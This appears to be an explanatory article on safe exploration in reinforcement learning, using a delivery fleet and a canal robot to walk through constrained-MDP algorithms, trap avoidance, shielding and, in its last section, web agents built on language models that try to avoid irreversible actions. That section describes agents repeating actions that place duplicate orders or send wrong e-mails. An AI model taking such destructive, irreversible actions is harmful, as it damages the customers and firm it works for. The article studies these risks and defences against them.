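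"Strict" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns. During learning, Liu and colleagues measure violation in the cancelling form, and the returned policy is a mixture that picks one of the policies from the learning period at random. If those policies had expected costs of 8, 2, 8 and 2 minutes, the mixture would have an expected cost of exactly five minutes and would count as no violation. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues warn about collisions and damaged equipment during training, but a strict result by itself doesn't prevent them. It provides safe convergence but not safe exploration, so a firm that trains on real deliveries also needs one of the stricter requirements for the learning period.

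### Learning without breaking the limit

A learner that starts with no information can't avoid violations, because it can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. To be safe from the first day, it needs prior information. In most of the research, this is an assumed *strictly safe policy*, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. For the vans, this could be a routine with the cooling unit at full power and very short door openings.

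Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how to use such a policy. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, keeps two biased estimates for every action in every state. The reward estimate is deliberately too high, which makes untried actions attractive. The cost estimate is deliberately too high as well, which keeps the learner away from actions that might be unsafe. Both margins shrink as data comes in, and four times as many visits halve them. Each day the algorithm does the following:

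1. It computes a cautious cost for the known safe policy, using the inflated estimates.
2. If that is at or above the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, the van runs the safe policy again.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm considers every policy whose cautious cost is within the limit and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Suppose the safe routine causes three warm minutes and the limit is five. The midpoint is four, so the van repeats the routine until the routine's cautious cost falls below four. After that, the learner can use a policy with an estimated cost of 3.8 and a margin of 1, because the total of 4.8 is under the limit. It can't yet use a policy with an estimate of 4.2 and a margin of 1.5, although that policy may well be safe. It can use that policy once the margin shrinks to 0.7, which brings the total to 4.9.

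With high probability, every policy that the algorithm runs is within the limit, and the regret still grows like √*K*. The cost of this safety appears in the constant. Compared with Efroni and colleagues' methods, the regret bound is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{H}{b - c_0},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of the safe policy. For the vans that is 20/2, or ten. (There is also a fixed term that doesn't grow with *K*.)

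The 2021 paper's second algorithm is for a firm that doesn't know a strictly safe policy but does know a specific cost, below the limit, that some policy achieves. It adjusts a penalty on cost and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, which keeps the cancelling violation below a constant however long learning lasts. This guarantee still allows bad days that later cautious days make up for.

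OptPess-LP has to solve a linear program every day, and the program grows with the number of states. A fleet with many vans, customers and weather conditions has far too many states for this. *Linear function approximation* avoids listing the states by describing each state and action with a fixed set of features and learning a weight for each feature. In this setting, Kitamura and colleagues also combine no violation in any episode with regret of order √*K*, and their computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The best earlier method still broke the constraint, and its computing time grew like $K^H$, which is 10<sup>60</sup> for 1,000 days and 20 stops.

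Their method also runs the known safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is still too uncertain. In a simplified one-step version, they prove that the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of *K*. In other episodes, the method balances optimism about reward against caution about cost by repeatedly halving an interval. The drawback is a regret bound that grows with the fourth power of *H* and is again inversely proportional to the safe policy's margin. Kitamura and colleagues note that the coefficient of √*K* depends on the margin in this way for every existing safe method, and that nobody knows whether this dependence is necessary.

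### Exploring before the goal is fixed

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, found that staying safe requires almost no extra samples in *reward-free* learning, although the results so far suggest that safety always slows learning by a sizeable factor. In reward-free learning, the learner first explores without any reward, and only afterwards receives a goal and computes a policy for it. This would suit a firm that wants to study its vans once and then plan for speed in December and for fuel in March.

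SWEET uses the safe policy's margin for random actions. Each day the van follows a reference policy, but at a few chosen stops it takes a random action with a small probability. If there are *t* such stops and the probability at each is $\varepsilon_0$, the expected cost rises by at most $\varepsilon_0 t$ times the worst possible daily total. With two stops and a probability of 2%, the rise is at most 4% of 20 minutes, or 0.8 minutes. SWEET therefore requires the reference policy to have a cautious cost of at most 4.2 minutes, so that the expected cost stays within five minutes even with the random actions.

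The first reference policy is the known safe one. After each round, SWEET updates its model. Of the policies that pass the safety test, it then picks the one whose outcomes the model predicts least well and uses it as the next reference policy. SWEET stops exploring when even that policy's outcomes are predictable enough.

With high probability, every day of exploration is safe in expectation. Up to constant factors, learning takes no more episodes than in the best earlier results for learners with no safety constraint. This is plausibly because reward-free learning has to build an accurate model for every possible goal, which already takes a lot of data, so exploring safely adds little.

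The result assumes that the firm knows a safe policy and a lower bound on its margin, and that every limit the firm might later impose also leaves some room. A method that needs ten times as many days as another still matches it "up to constant factors". The comparison is between guarantees, not measured learning times.

### What a known safe policy buys

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of learning with and without a safe policy. It covers learners with several goals, such as speed and fuel, and presents versions of its algorithm for three levels of prior knowledge.

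In the first version, the firm knows a strictly safe policy and its cost. Every policy that the van follows is then safe with high probability, including on the first day, when the learner knows nothing else. On that day the algorithm chooses between the safe policy and completely random actions. It assumes that random actions cause the worst possible total, 20 minutes, and sets the probability of the safe policy so that the expected cost is exactly at the limit:

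$$\frac{20 - 5}{20 - 3} = \frac{15}{17} \approx 88\%.$$

On the remaining 12% of such days, the van acts at random all day and could warm the food for 20 minutes. This counts as zero violation because the requirement covers only the expected cost. The firm should check that it could accept such a day before relying on the guarantee.

In the second version, the firm knows the safe policy but not its cost. The learner runs the policy until it has measured the cost well enough and then continues as before, so there is still no violation. Every van follows the same policy during this phase, so a fleet can measure the cost in parallel.

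In the third version, the firm knows only that some strictly safe policy exists. The learner must first find one, and may break the limit while searching. It repeatedly puts more weight on whichever constraint its policies are violating most and adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted cost. When the accumulated costs are far enough below the limits, it stops searching and uses a random mixture of the policies it has tried as its safe policy. Every policy it runs after that is safe.

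If the search phase lasts $t_s$ episodes, the total hard violation is at most

$$d\, t_s,$$

where *d* is the number of steps that a constraint covers, 20 for the daily limit. This total doesn't grow however long the van operates afterwards, which is a much stronger guarantee than $K^{0.93}$. But the figure of *d* per episode is no real restraint, since no day can have more than 20 warm minutes anyway. The guarantee limits how long the dangerous phase lasts, and nothing limits how bad each day in it can be.

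The phase may also be long. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a learner that has to find a safe policy needs at most about

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A + n d^2}{\varrho^2}$$

episodes, where *n* is the number of constraints and ϱ is the margin of the safest policy. A learner that already has a policy with the same margin, and only has to measure its cost, needs about $d^2/\varrho^2$. With ten states, three actions, one constraint and a margin of two minutes, these come to 12 million and 100. Both are upper bounds, and real learners may need far fewer episodes, but the first grows with the number of states and actions while the second doesn't.

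How much a safe policy helps depends on its margin. The next table compares three starting routines. The second column applies Li and colleagues' rule for the first day, and the third gives the factor in OptPess-LP's regret bound. The last column gives the most van-days that Li and colleagues' method would need to measure the routine's cost, assuming the fleet will run a million van-days in total and the guarantee is allowed a 5% chance of failing.

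| Warm minutes under the safe routine | Share of first-day choices left for random actions | Regret factor | Van-days to measure the cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 5 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 12% | 10 | 14,600 |
| 4.5 | 3% | 40 | 233,000 |

A fleet of 1,000 vans could finish measuring the three-minute routine in about 15 days but might need most of a year for the 4.5-minute routine. Starting from a slower routine with a larger margin can therefore be worthwhile, because the learner will replace that routine anyway and its margin determines how freely the learner can experiment.

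Researchers argue that such policies are often available. The 2023 paper on augmented Lagrangians mentions a race car that drives slowly but stays on the track, and Huang and colleagues point to systems that engineers have already deployed and verified. The firm's obvious source is its own records of how experienced drivers handle chilled food. But the records have to match present conditions. A routine that caused three warm minutes a day in February may cause seven in July. A learner that still treated it as safe would then break the limit even on days when it fell back on that routine.

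## Exploring a real system when some states cannot be undone

The limits in the last section depend on each day starting afresh. Even if a van does badly on Monday, it leaves the depot again on Tuesday and the learner gets another day of data. Some mistakes make a fresh start impossible. Suppose the firm tries out a small delivery robot that drives on pavements. It can drop down a step but can't climb one, and part of its area runs along a canal. If it drives into the canal, it can't collect any more data to learn from.

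Whether a state is forbidden and whether the robot can get out of it are separate matters.

| | The robot can get out | The robot can't get out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | It blocks a cycle lane for a minute | It falls into the canal |
| Permitted | It waits on an ordinary pavement | It drops into a sunken courtyard that has steps but no ramp |

The courtyard is easy to overlook because no rule forbids it and every move that leads there would pass a plan check. A *trap* is a set of states, such as the canal or the courtyard, from which the agent can't reach the rest. An environment is *ergodic* if it has no traps, so that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration methods with strong guarantees assume ergodicity, although most physical systems would break before the learner had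 explored much.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Without that assumption, wanting to learn the best behaviour can itself be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for a very general kind of learner. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the average reward that policy π can expect in environment ν after history *h*, with later rewards counting less. $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate,

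$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

This requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from whatever state it has reached. A robot at the bottom of the canal meets the requirement, because no action there earns any reward.

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
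2. In the real environment, no behaviour leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.
3. Chances to be destroyed keep coming up. Some recognisable situation recurs without end, and some fixed way of acting for *k* steps from there destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε.

The conclusion is that the agent gets destroyed with probability 1.

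To see why, suppose the robot has driven over a narrow plank to a mooring ten times and found nothing there. Another environment could have looked exactly the same so far but give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh crossing. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. If it never crosses again, its rewards will stay below the maximum by a fixed amount forever. The same reasoning applies after eleven crossings or a million, so the agent must try every possible behaviour infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each crossing has a one in a thousand chance of ending in the canal, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

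One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea by jumping, and would have to repeat the test if it survived.

According to the theorem, destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible, where "inaccessible" means that premise 3 is no longer true. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in the second case as incapacitated, since an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane has presumably lost control of it. This is reasonable for an autopilot, but destruction can also become inaccessible harmlessly. If the firm puts a fence along the canal, the robot can't fall in and has lost nothing that matters to the firm.

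A nearly identical result holds for agents that only become optimal on average over time. Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret, so it is more surprising that it also leads agents into traps.

The theorem gives no time scale, so a robot with a working life of five years may well survive. It also depends heavily on the first premise, but a firm that knows how planks and canals work doesn't need a robot that treats every computable environment as possible. The result is a good reason to abandon full optimality as a goal where traps exist, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how dangerous a particular robot is.

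### A mentor, a prior or pessimism

All the replies to the theorem give up the first premise, and they differ in what they put in its place.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It normally acts on its current beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's and can be higher.

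Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and others were traps that took away 30 points a step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor.

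The mentor in this test knew what the robot does not, so the test shows that Mentee makes good use of such a mentor but gives little evidence about a mentor who also has to guess. Mentee may also enter a trap while acting on its own beliefs, since only its exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor veto actions instead if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up, but they doubt that mentors always can. For example, an experienced driver may never have taken a trolley across a frozen canal and might not think to forbid it.

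Another reply is to rely on prior knowledge and stop exploring once it is no longer worthwhile. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples can be adapted to the firm's robot. The robot's usual route earns 0.5 a step. Trying a gate to a shortcut earns 1 a step if the gate is open and 0 if it is still shut. The robot's prior gives a 50% chance that the gate never opens and a 25% chance that it is already open, with the rest spread over later times. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, trying the gate once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the robot tries. But if the robot finds the gate still shut at step 100, the chance that it will ever open is 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the robot never tries again.

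This robot will miss a gate that opens at step 5,000, which seems a fair tradeoff for avoiding the theorem's conclusion. However, the robot is only as safe as its prior. It will drive onto a frozen canal if it starts out nearly certain that the ice will hold.

A pessimistic agent guards against this by considering many possible models of the world and choosing the policy that does best under the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter developed this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They proved that, given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody has listed the dangerous kinds. If even one plausible model predicts that the ice will break, the robot stays off it. But a pessimistic agent barely explores on its own, so Cohen and Hutter's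 agent also needs a mentor.

### Keeping a way home

If the firm has no mentor, it can limit the robot to exploring places the robot can get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a beginner flying a model helicopter, who lifts it a few centimetres, puts it down again, and stays low enough that switching it off does no damage.

In their definition, the firm may recall the robot at a random time *T*. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if a single return policy exists such that

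$$\Pr(\text{the robot reaches home} \mid \text{it explores until } T \text{, then follows the return policy}) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about the map. Moldovan and Abbeel show that three simpler definitions go wrong:

- *Marking each action as safe or unsafe.* The number of repetitions matters too. If a wet ramp has a 2% chance of tipping the robot into the canal, crossing it once leaves a 98% chance of getting home, but crossing it ten times leaves 82%.
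- *Requiring only that some way back exists.* Suppose a yard has two exits, one leading home and one dropping into the canal, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A way back certainly exists, but any plan for using it fails half the time.
- *Using the average of the possible maps.* Suppose a ramp is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability. In the average map, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts almost certainly succeed. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

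Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average map but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. For a move that is either possible or not, with probability *p* of being possible, the penalty is

$$2p(1-p).$$

For the ramp, *p* is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5 for each attempt. This lowers the estimated chance of getting home from nearly 100% to 0, although the true chance is 50%. With *p* = 0.99, the estimate is 98% and the true chance is 99%. In both cases the estimated chance of failure is twice the true chance, so the method is conservative.

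The planner first works out the best return policy, then looks for the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the condition. It repeats this after every step because each new observation changes the map.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

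| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A 98% requirement based on the average map did just as badly. With the safe planner, the rover learned more under a 98% requirement than with no requirement, and more still under a 70% requirement. But these results come from a single area, and a rover that accepts a 30% chance of not getting back will sometimes get stuck. The safe planner was also slower, taking 5.9 seconds per step with the 98% requirement, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain exploration.

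A rover that keeps a way back can still pass through forbidden states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires the rover to stay in safe states and keep a way back to them. On a simulated Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, this method explored over 80% of the ground the rover could safely reach. A version that checked only the safety of each state soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target, and a version that checked only for a way back was unsafe.

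Checking the way back takes time, which a moving robot may not have. In *real-time search*, the robot must choose its next action within a fixed time, long before it has a full path to the goal. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) found that existing methods could perform poorly in environments with dead ends. Their alternative uses part of each time slot to search towards the goal and part to try to prove that the next stretch leads to a safe state. If the proof doesn't finish in time, the robot can fall back on a route it has already proved safe. The safety guarantee holds only if the environment has certain properties, but the methods also performed well in a simulated environment without them.

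### Growing a safe region

A robot can also explore its controller's settings instead of places. One such setting is how sharply the robot corrects its steering, and a bad setting can tip it over. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which starts from a setting known to be safe and gradually extends the safe region.

Its standard form needs an estimate of the safety margin at each setting, with an error range, and a limit *L* on how fast the margin can change. If the margin at setting *a* is at least $l(a)$, then another setting $a'$ is safe whenever

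$$l(a) - L\,|a - a'| \ge 0.$$

Suppose setting 4 has a margin of at least 3, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit. Then every setting from 1 to 7 is safe. If the robot tests 7 and finds a margin of at least 1.5, the safe region extends to 8.5. SafeOpt divides its tests between settings that might be the best and settings that might extend the region. Margins shrink near the true limit, so each test there extends the region by less.

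With high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting, and it gets close to the best setting it can reach without doing so. That setting may be far from the best safe one. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling the pressure waves that heat can cause in a combustion chamber, demonstrates this with a problem whose safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, with the best at 14. Starting in the lower range, SafeOpt found the best setting there but never reached 14.

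The robot could switch from 9 to 14 without passing through 10, 11 and 12, but it doesn't because it can't tell from its measurements that 14 is safe. The firm could provide other evidence, such as a manufacturer's test at 14. In the *BOATS* example, a few safe starting points near the best setting would have been enough.

### Intervening before the violation

SafeOpt treats each test as a whole, either safe or unsafe, but a robot with a bad steering setting wobbles before it falls. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this warning to test settings that nobody has shown to be safe.

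Their method begins like SafeOpt. It then learns which backup setting can recover the robot from which states, for example that setting 4 still works at a tilt of up to 10 degrees. It tries distant settings such as 14 only after learning this. It monitors the robot throughout each test and switches to the backup if the robot reaches the edge of the states from which recovery is known to work. If the robot never reaches that edge, the method has found a new safe region, which it explores in the same way.

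Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the method finds the best safe setting overall and avoids failures with high probability. They also tested it on a real pendulum balanced by a rotating arm. The method removes SafeOpt's main weakness without allowing a violation, but it works only when dangers build up slowly enough for someone to notice, so it wouldn't help with a setting that burns out the motor at once.

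*Shielding* applies the same idea to every action, allowing it only if the backup could still save the robot afterwards. Suppose the robot is driving towards the canal at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. The edge is 2.5 metres away. If the learned policy's next action is to continue at the same speed for half a second, the robot will have only 1.5 metres left to stop. The shield simulates this, rejects the action and brakes instead.

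This keeps the robot out of the canal, but the backup ignores the delivery. A robot working near the water may spend much of its day braking to a halt. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues address this in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches for a recovery that is safe and also makes progress, such as turning along the towpath. The planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses the learned policy's estimates of later rewards. The policy also learns from the recoveries, so it gradually stops proposing actions that the shield would reject.

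Banerjee and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe during and after training, and that the reward lost through imperfect recoveries shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. In their experiments, the trained policies rarely needed the shield and achieved higher reward than several leading alternatives. The proof relies on an accurate model of how the robot moves. If the robot needs 4 metres to brake on icy ground and the model predicts less, the shield will allow actions that send the robot into the canal.

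### Looser and tighter limits in experiments

The shielding result suggests that a safety rule can greatly reduce reward without adding any safety. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. It modifies ATACOM, a safety layer that changes a robot's actions near a limit. ATACOM scales down any motion at right angles to the limit and leaves motion along the limit alone, so it also slows the robot when it is trying to move away from danger. The modified version intervenes only if an action would bring the robot closer to the limit.

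The experiments used three simulated tasks: an industrial arm playing air hockey, a simpler flat arm playing the same game, and a drone following a figure-of-eight path around a pillar. Each experiment had 15 training runs with different random numbers. The new rule sped up learning in all three tasks and improved performance overall compared with the original ATACOM. Violations stayed close to zero under both rules. They were lower or similar under the new rule, except in the first epochs, when this looser rule allowed more movement. An ordinary learner without a safety layer still broke limits at the end of training in the drone task and in one version of the flat-arm task.

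In theory, the looser rule is as safe as the original, since it only stops interfering with moves that lead away from the limit. Magliano and colleagues claim the same guarantee for both, provided that the model and the constraints are exact. But their model of the industrial arm left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller, which they suggest may explain some small violations when the arm moved faster. A few extra violations in the first epochs don't matter for an arm in a simulator, but they could end the canal robot's run before the looser rule has any benefit.

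Too much caution can also leave a learner with a poor policy. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long path always costs 4. The learner has to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes at or below 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average but 20 in its worst episodes, so the long path is the right choice.

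They compared a learner that considers only average cost, a cautious learner called WCSAC, and their own method, ORAC. During training, ORAC picks actions using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so it visits places that might turn out well. OptPess-LP, from the last section, instead inflates its cost estimates. The table shows how many of ten runs found the long path and the average number of training steps, counting each failed run as 500,000 steps.

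| Learner | Runs, 15% chance of a guard | Steps | Runs, 10% chance of a guard | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost only | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| WCSAC | 6 | 308,000 | 3 | 425,000 |
| ORAC | 10 | 230,000 | 8 | 263,000 |

When WCSAC failed, it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it properly. They built the maze partly to show this, and they had to add a small bonus near the long path because learners in early experiments got stuck. ORAC's advantage was smaller in more complex tasks. In one navigation task with a strict limit, ORAC earned 32.8 and WCSAC 32.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a simulation of heating a building through power cuts, ORAC's reward was clearly better (−1,299 compared with −1,418) at about the same worst-case cost.

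ORAC is meant to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training. This suits a maze in which meeting the guard carries a 20-point penalty and the next episode starts as usual. If meeting the guard destroyed the robot, exploring with optimistic cost estimates would be the wrong approach.

A learner can also become optimistic about cost by accident. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify this as a major reason why learners break their limits during training in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Suppose three actions each have a true cost of 10, and the learner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but a learner trying to reduce cost picks the lowest one. The lowest estimate is 8 unless all three are 12, so it averages 8.5. If the limit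 is 9, the chosen action will usually look safe even though its true cost is over the limit. The learner then uses this low estimate to judge the earlier actions that lead to this choice, so their costs are underestimated too.

Gao, Ding and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard methods with the true average over 1,000 episodes, and found that both methods consistently underestimated the cost. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts the extra cost over time so that the estimates don't become too high. They tested it on four navigation tasks and four simulated running robots, with six runs per method and a cost limit of 25 per episode. MICE broke the limit much less than the baselines and usually earned similar or higher rewards. With the running robots, it stayed within the limit throughout training.

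Adding a fixed extra cost everywhere worked less well. It lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So the improvement seems to come from correcting the estimates in the right places rather than from general caution.

MICE can add an unsafe state to its memory only after entering it, which rules it out for canals unless the memory is filled from another source. Gao, Ding and colleagues suggest filling it from existing data when unsafe states are too expensive to visit, as in autonomous driving. The firm could use its records of where hand-pushed trolleys have got stuck or tipped over.

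### Learning inside a learned model

The robot can also make its mistakes in a model learned from its own data. The firm drives the robot around safe areas, fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and trains the policy inside that model. The robot can then violate the constraint thousands of times by falling into a simulated canal.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) uses short simulated runs of this kind and heavily penalises any that reach an unsafe state. The method addresses dangers that the robot can avoid by looking a short way ahead. In experiments on several simulated robots, it led to fewer violations while achieving competitive rewards.

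The size of the penalty depends on how early the robot's fate is sealed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and a robot that has fallen in loses *C* points at every later step. If the fall can become unavoidable up to *H* steps before it happens, the robot may collect up to *H* full rewards on the way. For even the worst safe policy to score better, the penalty must satisfy

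$$C > \frac{1}{0.99^H} - 1.$$

This is about 0.11 for *H* = 10 and 1.73 for *H* = 100.

Errors in the model add up over the steps of a trip. If the model's probability for any event in the next step is wrong by at most ε, its probability of a fall within *H* steps is wrong by at most *Hε*. With an error of 0.1% per step and a trip of 100 steps, a policy that falls on 1% of trips in the model could fall on up to 11% of real trips.

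The model's actual error is often larger near traps than elsewhere, because the robot has avoided them and has little data there. Training makes this worse, because if the model wrongly shows a solid path across the corner of the canal, the policy will learn to use it as a shortcut. The same selection for lucky errors lowers the cost estimates in Gao, Ding and colleagues' experiments.

The firm can train the policy on several models that all fit the data and require it to be safe in each. If any model shows water at the corner, the policy avoids it. The models may still all be wrong in the same way, so the real robot should also have a shield, preferably one that uses measured braking distances instead of the learned models.

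### Whether an excursion is worth the risk

Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left, each worth 1. It could leave its permitted pavement to look for a shortcut along the towpath. The excursion costs 5. If the robot gets back, there is a 30% chance that it has found a route worth 0.2 more per step, which is an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60. But with probability *q* the robot ends up in the canal and loses all 1,000. The excursion pays if

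$$60(1-q) > 5 + 1000q,$$

which means that *q* has to be below about 5.2%.

The limit on *q* barely changes when the robot has more steps left. With 10,000 steps, it is 5.6%, because the robot has ten times as much to gain and ten times as much to lose. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain is 6 and the limit falls to 0.9%.

The calculation covers only one excursion. If the robot makes twenty, each with a 1% risk, it has an 18% chance of ending in the canal, even though each excursion passes the test. The firm also has to know *q*. To be 95% confident from trials alone that *q* is below 5%, it would need 59 excursions in a row without a loss, far more than it wanted to make. The methods above matter in practice because a return path or a shield can lower *q* without the firm having to risk robots to measure it.

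The answer also depends on who shares the gain. If twenty robots can use the new route, the expected gain is 1,200 while the firm still risks only one robot, so the excursion is worthwhile for any *q* below 54%. Risking a cheap robot this way may be sensible, since the firm owns everything it could lose.

But the robot could also hit a rower as it falls in. The calculation leaves out this harm, so its result is the same for a busy canal as for an empty one. The firm could include the harm by counting an injury as 100,000. If it assumes that every fall causes an injury, a single robot's excursion is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.054%. With twenty robots sharing the gain, the limit rises to about 1.2%, so the rower may face over twenty times the risk because the firm has more robots.

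A larger number would lower both limits, but the sum would be no fairer to the rower, who doesn't benefit from the faster deliveries and hasn't agreed to the risk. Payment afterwards may make up for a damaged boat, but not for a death. Someone other than the firm has to decide what risk the robot may impose on people on the towpath before it goes near there. The firm can then use the sum to choose among the excursions within that limit.

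## Letting software agents try actions before committing them

Software also has traps, like the canal in the last section. Suppose the firm gives a language model access to its booking site, customer database and e-mail account, and asks it to sort out next week's deliveries. This system is a *language-model agent*, which reads the current page or file, chooses an action, carries it out and repeats. The agent can close a menu it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an e-mail that gave 300 customers the wrong delivery time once they have read it.

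Most of these agents choose one action at a time based on what they currently see, so an early mistake can put the goal out of reach. *Tree search* lets an agent recover from such mistakes. At each step the agent proposes several actions, scores them and follows the best one. If that goes badly, it returns to an earlier page and tries another. Older methods return by reloading the starting page and repeating the actions that led to the earlier page. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these methods for assuming that every action is reversible. If one of the repeated actions places an order, the agent may place it twice.

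### Searching a website without changing it

The web agent WebOperator distinguishes temporary state, such as open tabs and half-filled forms, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the server. It calls an action *destructive* if it changes persistent state. The agent can't see the server, so it has to guess which actions are destructive. Before acting, it flags any button click or press of the Enter key, unless the label is something harmless like "search" or "back". Afterwards, it checks the type of network request, since GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it.

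The agent ranks actions by expected reward and safety. It tries safe actions early and postpones destructive ones. After a destructive action, it discards every saved page and starts a new search from the current page, because the saved pages may no longer match the server.

Before it returns to an earlier page, WebOperator rehearses the route in a second browser tab. It jumps to the nearest page that it can open by address and repeats the remaining clicks, comparing the page with its stored copy before each one. If they differ, it gives up and leaves the main tab alone. (The second tab talks to the same server as the first, so a destructive button that the agent mistook for a safe one would still work there.)

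With GPT-4o as its language model, WebOperator solved 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other sites. Reported success rates for earlier tree-search agents with the same model ranged from 19.2% to 37.2%. Dihan and colleagues also tested their agent on a smaller set of tasks, adding its parts one at a time. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

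| Version of the agent | Tasks solved out of 155 |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no backtracking | 85 |
| Ordinary tree search | 80 |
| Detection of destructive actions, direct jumps to saved pages | 80 |
| Ranking by safety and context | 91 |
| Rehearsal in a second tab | 93 |

Ordinary tree search solved slightly fewer tasks than no backtracking. Detecting destructive actions didn't help until the agent also used that information to rank its options. Differences of two or five tasks could easily be due to chance, so the table is better evidence for ranking options than for trying actions before committing them.

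The benchmark counts solved tasks but not the damage done along the way. Only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance turned out to be destructive, but a false alarm does little harm. Missing a destructive action is worse. Because the agent treats links as safe, it might click one that cancels a customer's subscription, and checking the network traffic afterwards would be too late to prevent that.

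### Predicting what an action will do

An agent can avoid this by predicting the result of an action without touching the site. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three language models could do that. When asked which of two pages would follow an action, the models were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote out the whole procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched how the software worked. Giving them a relevant tutorial raised that to between 85% and 95%.

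As with the robot's learned model, errors accumulate over successive steps. If a model had an 86% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the others, it would get ten in a row right only 22% of the time. In the experiments, looking more than two steps ahead brought no further improvement for an agent that relied on the model's own knowledge.

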